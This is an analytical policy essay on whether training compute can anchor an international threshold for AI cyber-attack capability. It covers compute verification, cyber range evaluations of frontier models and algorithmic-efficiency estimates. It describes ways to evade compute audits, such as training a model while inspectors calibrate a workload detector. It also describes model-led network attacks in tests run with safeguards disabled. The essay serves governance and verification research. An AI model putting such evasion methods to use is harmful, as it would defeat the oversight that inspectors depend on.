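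Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. OpenAI hasn't confirmed how the two models are related. Some of the gain also came from letting o1-high think for longer before answering, which doesn't count as training compute.

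Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have lowered the loss only slightly. In the scaling law L = E + a/C^b, L is the loss and C is the training compute. If b were 0.15, for example, ten per cent more compute would remove about 1.4% of the loss above E.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model. Over 8,000 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that this training took one-fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Based on the earlier total for V3, that is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which brings the two stages together to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's figure for the sister model, R1, is about the same. The reinforcement learning alone used more than six times the compute that MIRI's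 draft allows for post-training.

These results are for mathematics and science, and the gain in hacking skill from the same training could be larger or smaller. But they show that two models with the same total training compute can differ widely depending on how their developers divided it.

No developer of a leading 2026 model appears to have published how its training compute was split between pre-training and post-training. Epoch AI says that pre-training took 90% to 99% of the total when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. In 2025 it found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and thought that reasoning training could soon take most of the total. Growth at that pace can't last, because once post-training takes most of the budget, it can only grow as fast as the budget does. Negotiators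 should probably plan for post-training to take around half of the compute in the strongest models, though this is a guess from a trend more than a year old.

If post-training accounts for half of training compute, a rule that counts only pre-training understates the total by a factor of two. That is tolerable when thresholds are powers of ten. A more serious problem is that operations in the two stages contribute unequally to capability, which a simple sum ignores. A rule could weight post-training compute before adding it, but nobody knows what the weight should be. It would depend on the quality of the tasks and rewards, and on the base model, since reinforcement learning achieves little with a weak one. Epoch AI concludes that researchers still poorly understand how the different uses of compute contribute to capability, let alone how they interact.

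It is better for the parties to declare pre-training and post-training compute separately, with a threshold for each, as MIRI proposes. They can then change one threshold without renegotiating the other, and a model with modest pre-training and very heavy reinforcement learning would stand out.

### Checking a declared total

A declaration is useful to a rival only if the rival can check it. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) writes that auditors have to confirm both that the compute they can see was used as the developer says and that there is no compute they can't see.

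An inventory of chips sets an upper limit on the training compute a site could have used. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and its owner declares a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days. The site could have done 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed, or 3.9 × 10^25 at 50% utilisation. The declared run is therefore possible, but even at 50% utilisation the site could also have trained a second model with nearly as much compute. The spare capacity might instead have been used to serve customers or been idle, and the inventory can't show which.

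Workload logs can also be used to count the operations in a training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company record every job on its machines, with the type of chip, the chip-hours, the person responsible, the code and data, and links to any other jobs it started. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose. It would publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would then verify it. Multiplying a training run's logged chip-hours by the chips' rated speed and utilisation gives a total number of operations, which can be compared with the total calculated from parameters and tokens.

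Dean and Larsen don't think that basic logging would withstand a company determined to cheat. The company might, for example, use computers outside the logged system or label research that improves its models as something else. They argue that further auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. Nobody has yet shown this in practice, and they say in the blog post introducing the plan that they are not very confident in any given detail.

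The 6% also refers to how a company's compute divides between purposes, so it isn't the error in one model's training total. A developer with 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation does about 1.6 × 10^27 operations a year. If 6% of that could go unaccounted for, about 9.5 × 10^25 operations could be missing, almost enough to train an undeclared model at the American threshold of 10^26. A treaty therefore needs the auditors' error to be small compared with the threshold, which a small percentage of a very large company's total may not be.

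Electricity use provides a check on training compute that doesn't rely on the developer's software. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 310 gigawatt-hours, which gives a rough ratio of operations to energy. At that ratio, a site drawing 100 megawatts for 90 days could do about 3.5 × 10^26 operations if it did nothing but train. The ratio changes with each generation of chips, so inspectors would have to calibrate it for each site, much as seismologists had to correct for the rock under Kazakhstan when estimating the size of Soviet nuclear tests.

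Finer measurements of power can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the current in a cable from outside, to record 23.4 hours of a chip's supply current while the chip idled, trained a model or ran one. Kimpson fitted a detector only to the permitted work (idling and running a model), and the detector flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

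This is a strong result. The detector shows that training is happening, which would help inspectors confirm that a data centre declared as serving customers does only that, but it doesn't count the operations. It would probably not detect synthetic data generation either, because that is the same kind of work as answering customers, so anyone who wants to count those operations still needs logs.

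The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate detectors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 270,000 false alarms a day, and inspectors would have to combine signals or act only on repeated alarms. The worst failure occurs if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record what permitted work looks like, because the detector can then learn to accept training and miss it later. To prevent this, inspectors would have to control that first recording themselves.

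None of this is ready for a treaty. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A duty to declare training compute is less demanding, because chip inventories, logs and electricity bills already exist in some form. But each government would still have to let the other's auditors, or a joint body, inspect them.

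### Estimating a total without access

Without that access, the error grows quickly. An outsider has little use for the design formula if the developer keeps the number of parameters and tokens secret, and has to estimate from the chips instead. Suppose an intelligence agency knows the number of chips and the length of the run to within 25% each, and knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%. If the errors all point the same way, the highest estimate is 4.6 times the lowest, or a little over a factor of two either side of the middle.

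That is close to Epoch AI's typical error of 2.2 for estimates from test scores, though the agreement is partly luck because the example's inputs are invented. In a real case, an agency might not know that the run had taken place, or which of several models the chips were training. The split between pre-training and post-training and the amount of synthetic data would be even harder to guess from outside.

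Published estimates may also count compute differently from the law. Epoch AI adds pre-training and post-training compute together but leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts. A model listed just below 10^25 FLOP in its database could therefore be above the European threshold even if the estimate were right.

Training compute therefore passes the first test for a yield measure only if the parties open their records. With logs, chip inventories and an agreed list of what counts, estimating a declared run's compute to within about 30% is a reasonable goal. That is better than the factor-of-two uncertainty in nuclear test yields that the superpowers accepted in 1974. Without access, outsiders' estimates are typically off by a factor of about two, even when they know that the run took place.

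## Testing how well compute predicts cyber capability

An accurate count of operations helps a cyber agreement only if models trained with more compute are better at attacking networks. To test this, researchers must compare training compute with a measure of cyber capability. The three main ways to measure that capability are timing models against human experts, having models attack simulated networks, and combining many test scores into an index.

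### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses a model's skill as a length of human work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the method for software tasks, and others have adapted it to hacking. Researchers collect tasks of different lengths, find out how long a human expert needs for each, and have the model try them all. Models mostly succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so the researchers can fit a curve of this kind:

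p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that an expert completes in time t, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. Some researchers prefer to report the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is shorter than h and equals a quarter of it if β is 1.

Sean Peters, an independent researcher, applied the method to offensive security in June 2025. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) put the horizon of the best models at six minutes and its doubling time at roughly five months. Peters then founded Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, which based a second study on the work of ten security professionals (Peters, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*).

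The second study used 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours, compared with 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Results also depend on a model's tools and the compute used to run it. For example, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus raised its token limit from two million to ten million.

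The two studies' results can't be compared directly. Going from a six-minute to a three-hour time horizon takes almost five doublings, or about 28 months at the Lyptus rate, but Opus 4.6 came out only eight months after the first study, so most of the difference must come from the method. A treaty that used time horizons would have to specify the tasks, the human timings and the token limit, or the parties could get very different results for the same model.

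The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has its own set of tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small self-contained systems. It reports the 80% horizon and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. By this stricter measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any one model moved that figure only between 4.1 and 5.0, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

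Two models released in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat this trend and came close to the limit of what the test can measure. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. If a model never fails, there is no drop in its success rate from which to estimate its horizon, which could be 15 hours or 150. The expert times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

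### Simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine its skills into a whole attack. AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small corporate network that AISI estimated would take a human expert 14 hours, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that with a budget of ten million tokens, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run at any budget reached step 22.

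Those results ran to February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. A later version of the model finished that range in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

AISI needed a harder range, so it spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of a fictional research company. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the model to find. The model started on an attacker's computer with access to the network but no passwords. AISI told it to take administrative control of the research systems and gave it no other guidance.

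AISI published results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026. The run counts below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and the times and costs come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
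| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network's defences, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. But the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to alarms, and some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services directly, without breaking into the outer machines. The mistake matters less for comparing the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

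OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said that its results supported the rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. Irregular, another outside evaluator, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. "Hardened" evidently covers a wide range of defences, and a treaty that used the word would have to define it.

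Irregular also found much smaller gaps between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on separate tasks than on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and Sol 94%. On finding and exploiting flaws, the scores were 100% and 85%, and on avoiding detection they were almost equal, at 52% and 51%. Models this close on single tasks can be far apart on a long attack because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If a model completes each step with probability q, it completes an attack of n steps with probability q^n. Over 32 steps, a model that is 95% reliable at each step succeeds 19% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable succeeds 72% of the time. The formula exaggerates the effect because real models can retry a failed step, but a gradual gain in skill can still produce a sudden jump in the ability to carry out an attack. Even if compute raised skill smoothly,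 negotiators would find it hard to predict how much compute would produce that jump.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the training compute of any of these three models. The New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is probably well above the total for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on fewer chips. But without comparable figures for the other two models, the Zero Energy result can't show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better training. The same is true of the gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which needed about a third as much time.

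### Combining tests into an index

Individual tests go out of date quickly, and developers run different ones. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) addresses this by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI. Indexes of this type give each test a difficulty d and each model an ability θ, and assume that a model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − d))), where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the scores together puts the models on one scale, even those that never took the same test, provided that enough other models' scores connect the tests they took.

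In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that, by this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). At least one test in the index has since stopped being informative. ExploitBench asks models to exploit 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In June it was one of the newer benchmarks that could still separate the leading models, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100%.

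The index mostly measures how well models build exploits. Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws in source code that the best models hadn't already mastered, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. The rise may reflect spending as well as capability. Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners.

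All but one of the tests in the index concern attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that such tests leave out how AI helps defenders, so even a perfect index would measure skill rather than likely damage.

### Plotting capability against compute

Lyptus, AISI and Epoch AI all plot their results against the date rather than training compute. No public study seems to directly regress cyber scores on training compute. This is a serious gap for anyone drafting a compute threshold for cyber capability, though evidence from general tasks partly fills it.

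A horizon that doubles every 5.7 months grows 4.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models grows fivefold a year. If compute were the only cause, the horizon would rise roughly as compute to the power 0.9 (log 4.3 / log 5 ≈ 0.9), so ten times the compute would give about eight times the horizon. But algorithms, data and post-training also improved over the same years, and the horizon's growth over time includes their effects.

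One way to separate them is to compare models of different sizes from the same family, which share the same algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They tested whether the models fit this relation:

log Y = α + γ log A + γ log C

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and α and γ are constants. A doesn't change within a model family, so a plot of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line with slope γ.

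Whitfill and colleagues allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted one slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained about 91% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels, over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattens for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size and used its compute inefficiently. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, the figure rose to about 95%.

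These are good fits, but the study covered two families and used general tasks, not cyber ones. It also inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores instead of timing the tasks. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

Their data also implied that algorithmic efficiency was improving about 3.5-fold a year. If effective compute therefore grew 17.5-fold a year (5 × 3.5), the cyber horizon rose only with its square root. Ten times the compute with the same algorithms would then give about three times the horizon, not the eight times implied by the simple comparison of trends, which ignores better algorithms. Both figures are rough because nobody has measured γ for hacking, but the lower one is probably more accurate.

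Compute is less informative when the models come from different developers, as they would under a treaty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 with the pre-training compute of their base models. Models with similar compute had widely varying scores, partly because developers post-train them in different ways. The study therefore estimates a ceiling, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed. For a base model with 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, the ceiling is 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

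Zhang and colleagues tested whether the ceilings last by fitting them to one generation of models and checking them against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the old ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, the share fell outside that range because newer models kept scoring above the old ceiling for the same compute. Including compute improved the predictions only modestly. Across all the tasks, a ceiling based on compute missed its target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for one that ignored compute.

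A ceiling is in some ways what a regulator needs, because a regulator can use it to estimate how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute could be, and so how low to set a threshold. It is not a guarantee, since about one model in fifty is above it by design and a new training method could raise it for everyone. None of the six benchmarks tests hacking. Building exploits probably resembles mathematics more than it resembles the stable tasks, because a computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can give a model endless practice. If so, the cyber ceiling for a fixed amount of compute has been rising too.

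Results for Mythos Preview suggest that a model's cyber ability can also change a good deal late in training. Epoch AI found that an early internal version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version released in April was clearly ahead. AISI likewise got stronger results from a later version than from the one it first tested. These versions presumably shared the same pre-training, so their total compute may have differed very little, but Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would confirm this.

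A proper test would fit an equation like this to models with known compute:

log Y = a + γ log C + δT + e

Y is a model's cyber time horizon, C its training compute and T its release date. The constant δ measures general progress over time, and e is the variation that compute and date don't explain. For a treaty, the size of e matters as much as γ. Suppose γ is 0.5 and two models from the same month have the same compute, but one has four times the other's horizon. The developer of the weaker model would need 16 times the compute to catch up by scale alone, because horizon scales with C^γ and 16^0.5 = 4. If differences like this are common, a threshold that reliably covers every model with a given horizon has to be less than a tenth of the compute of a typical model with that horizon.

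Someone could run this regression now on open-weight models, for which developers often publish the number of parameters and training tokens. The strongest closed models would be harder to include, because Epoch AI bases some of its compute estimates for them on test scores, and using those estimates would mean partly assuming the relationship being tested.

### AISLE's experiment with small models

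The best-known evidence against a link between compute and cyber capability came from the company AISLE in April 2026. Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview and described several old flaws it had found in widely used software. AISLE gave the flawed code to much smaller models, most of them open-weight, to see whether they could spot the same flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort) reports the results.

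The first flaw was a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. A function copied data from the network into a fixed-size area of memory without checking that it would fit, which let an attacker take over the machine. AISLE isolated this function, explained where its input came from, and asked eight models to look for security problems. Each model answered once, with no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

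The second was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. It was much subtler, because the model had to notice that comparing two numbers goes wrong when they are very far apart. AISLE graded the answers from A+ to F. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole chain of reasoning in Anthropic's public account and suggested essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. The model took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one.

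After AISLE published these results, a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. AISLE then ran the repaired code through most of its models, usually three times each. The table shows these results next to the OpenBSD grades. The last column covers a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't, because it discards the attacker's input before using it.

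| Model | OpenBSD grade | Repaired FreeBSD code judged safe | Java program judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | A+ | 3 of 3 | No |
| Kimi K2 | A− | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ | 0 of 1 | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ | Not tested | No |
| gpt-oss-20b | C | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Codestral 2508 | D | 1 of 3 | No |
| Qwen3 32B | F | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |

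The models' ranking changes from one task to the next. DeepSeek R1 was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly the same as gpt-oss-120b. R1 dismissed the central problem in the OpenBSD code and wrongly flagged the repaired FreeBSD function every time, but it judged the Java program correctly in all four trials, while gpt-oss-120b got it wrong. For these two models, at least, total compute is of very little use in predicting which one does better on a particular task.

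Fort describes the Java results as close to inverse scaling, with small models beating large ones. Of 13 Anthropic models, only Opus 4.6 gave a clearly correct answer. But the test is one short puzzle, which AISLE first ran in May 2025, so it can't support a general claim about model size.

AISLE has a commercial interest in the essay's conclusion that the advantage in AI security lies in the systems that use models, not in the models themselves. The company, whose founder and chief scientist is Stanislav Fort, runs such a system, which finds and repairs software flaws using whichever models suit the job. But AISLE published the full transcripts, added the unflattering results on repaired code, and listed the limits of its tests.

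### Spotting a flaw and running an attack

Those limits are serious because AISLE picked out the vulnerable function for the models, and its prompts sometimes hinted at where the flaw was, for example by telling them to consider how numbers wrap around. Mythos Preview had to find the same flaws among a great deal of sound code. Models did far worse when Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning software, gave them whole files instead of single functions.

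The false alarms also weaken the result of eight out of eight. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-20b called the FreeBSD function vulnerable every time, repaired or not, so their verdict on the flawed version is weak evidence that they can tell the two apart. Each did work out how much space the function had left, so they weren't simply guessing, but a scanner also has to be right about sound code. The six models that had three tries at the repaired function wrongly flagged it in 12 of 18 runs. At that rate, scanning a program with 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, would produce more than 6,600 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, because a repaired function still looks a lot like the flawed one.

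One way to tell real flaws from false alarms is to build an exploit and see whether it works. Mythos Preview did this for the FreeBSD flaw, but none of the models AISLE tested did. When AISLE asked them how they would exploit the flaw, they gave sensible general answers. Anthropic's full attack code was more than three times the size of the available space, so Mythos Preview delivered it in 15 separate requests. None of the smaller models proposed this, though several suggested other approaches, which AISLE didn't test. Because the models had no tools, the experiment can't show whether they would have succeeded if they could have tested their attempts on a computer.

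Epoch AI reviewed Mythos Preview using different evidence and reached a compatible view. It found a clear advance in building exploits but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that.

Compute may be a poor guide to whether a model can recognise a serious flaw in code, but a reasonable guide to whether it can run an attack from start to finish without help. Models trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP or less can recognise a serious flaw when shown the right piece of code. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would not cover these models, and MIRI's cap of 10^24 would catch only some. Running a whole attack unaided is much harder. The models that have completed AISI's cyber ranges were all among the most capable available when AISI tested them, and probably among the most expensive to train.

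Even the second pattern is weaker than it looks, because AISI mostly tests leading models, and its Zero Energy results cover three models, all from one company. To test whether a high compute threshold separates models that can run an attack from those that can't, evaluators would need to run models trained with smaller, known amounts of compute through the same ranges, with the same tools and token limits.

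The distinction between the two capabilities also depends on who is using the model. A skilled team can choose the code to examine, discard false alarms and write the exploit itself, which is close to what AISLE does for defenders, so it might gain a lot from a model far below any threshold now in law. A novice needs a model that can do the whole job, so a threshold based on unaided attacks would restrict novices much more than state hackers.

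## Estimating how fast algorithmic efficiency lowers the compute needed

The models that can attack a network from start to finish unaided are probably among those trained with the most compute. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a compute threshold covers such models only as long as they still need that much compute. Negotiators therefore need to know how fast the requirement falls. Published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

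### Effective compute

Suppose a developer trains a series of models with the same algorithms and data, then plots their capability against training compute on a logarithmic scale. The points form a rising curve, and better methods move the curve to the left. If the developer now needs only a third of the compute for any given capability, the efficiency gain is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain:

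C_eff = G × C

Effective compute is the number of operations in the training run multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. If the reference date is 2025 and methods improve threefold in a year, a developer who used 10^25 FLOP in 2025 could match that model in 2026 with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer used 10^25 FLOP again, effective compute would be 3 × 10^25, and the new model would be as good as one trained with that much compute using 2025 methods. If the developer also used five times as many operations, effective compute would reach 1.5 × 10^26. That is 15 times the 2025 level, but a threshold written in plain FLOP would reflect only the fivefold increase in operations.

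*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, the product of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The first two factors are fairly well known. If the third were 10 instead of 3, effective compute would grow more than 37-fold a year.

Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for two rates. Frontier progress is the rate at which new methods improve the most capable models for a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Catch-up can be faster, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs (distillation). It is also easier to measure, because measuring frontier progress requires researchers to estimate how well an old method would have done with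 an amount of compute that nobody tried.

Frontier progress determines what the largest developers could still achieve under a cap, but catch-up progress matters more for a threshold meant to cover a known dangerous capability.

### Estimates from existing models and from experiments

The figure that people quote most often, about threefold a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on three standard collections of text, and started from a scaling law that separates the effects of model size and data:

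L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. To allow for progress, the paper replaces N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication. The fit gives the number of extra parameters and tokens that would have the same effect as a year of progress. Since training compute is about 6ND, these two estimates can be combined into one rate for compute.

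Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pre-training. Extended over nine years, it implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, but their data contain no direct example of a gain as large as 10,000-fold. They also warn that their work does not provide compelling evidence that developers can train extremely small models to match much larger ones.

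*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) replaces loss with a capability score that combines many benchmarks, much like Epoch AI's cyber index. It assumes this relation:

K = k log₁₀ C + b

Here k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in training compute adds to a model's capability score, and Δb is the number of points that better algorithms and data add in a year. The compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of 10^(Δb/k) a year, so the estimate is very sensitive to k. If Δb is nine points, the compute needed falls tenfold when k is nine, 5.6-fold when k is 12, and 32-fold when k is six. The study estimated k from only a dozen models, all from Meta's Llama series. Its main result was a sixfold fall a year, with intervals that ran from 2 to 50 depending on the model family, and a simpler regression gave 20-fold.

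Aaron Scher measured catch-up more directly in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and picked a series of capability levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, Scher fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and used the slope as the rate of catch-up. The median rate across the levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using Scher's own weights was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher forecast 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

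For example, the data include two Qwen models that Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The later one scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed would fall 40-fold over a full year. But the later model also reasons at length before it answers, so the extra compute needed to run it offsets some of the saving in training.

Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 study, reviewed all these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess was that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting both pre-training and post-training, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold.

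Later work in 2026 has added one substantial new measurement, which is much lower than earlier estimates. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September, took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. It trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe on the newest data cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is well below the 44-fold total from multiplying the two separate gains.

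| Estimate | Models | Yearly gain | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI (Scher) | 2023–2025, catch-up | 16 to 60 measured, 20 forecast | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training, a judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 2019–2025, small experiments | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

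The narrow range in the last row reflects only random error in one set of experiments. It doesn't mean that anyone knows the rate at the frontier to within a few per cent.

### Why the estimates disagree

Most of the estimates rest on very little data. Scher fits each trend line to only two to eight models, and one line implies a gain of 30,000-fold a year. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 244 million-fold a year.

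The fivefold drop in compute over that month was too fast to be algorithmic progress. xAI probably made up for less efficient methods with a great deal of compute, and a more efficient developer then reached the same level. If the first model with some dangerous hacking skill comes from an inefficient developer, the compute needed for that skill could drop several-fold within weeks, without any new discovery. Treaty negotiators who set a threshold from that first model would start with less margin than they thought.

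Efficiency gains are even harder to estimate because several leading developers don't publish their training compute, so researchers must either guess it or leave out the models that probably matter most. Benchmarks also tend to exaggerate progress, because developers tune new models to do well on tests that didn't exist when the older models were released.

Post-training makes some estimates of the efficiency gain too low and others too high. Ho and colleagues left it out, so their estimate misses the large gains from reasoning training. Scher's capability scores include those gains, but the compute figures mostly cover pre-training alone. This made little difference while post-training was a small share of total compute. For a 2026 model with half its compute in post-training, the same method would overstate the efficiency gain by a factor of two.

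The statistical models also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. But developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, which would make it hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower than one of these studies estimated. Anson Ho, who co-wrote that study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

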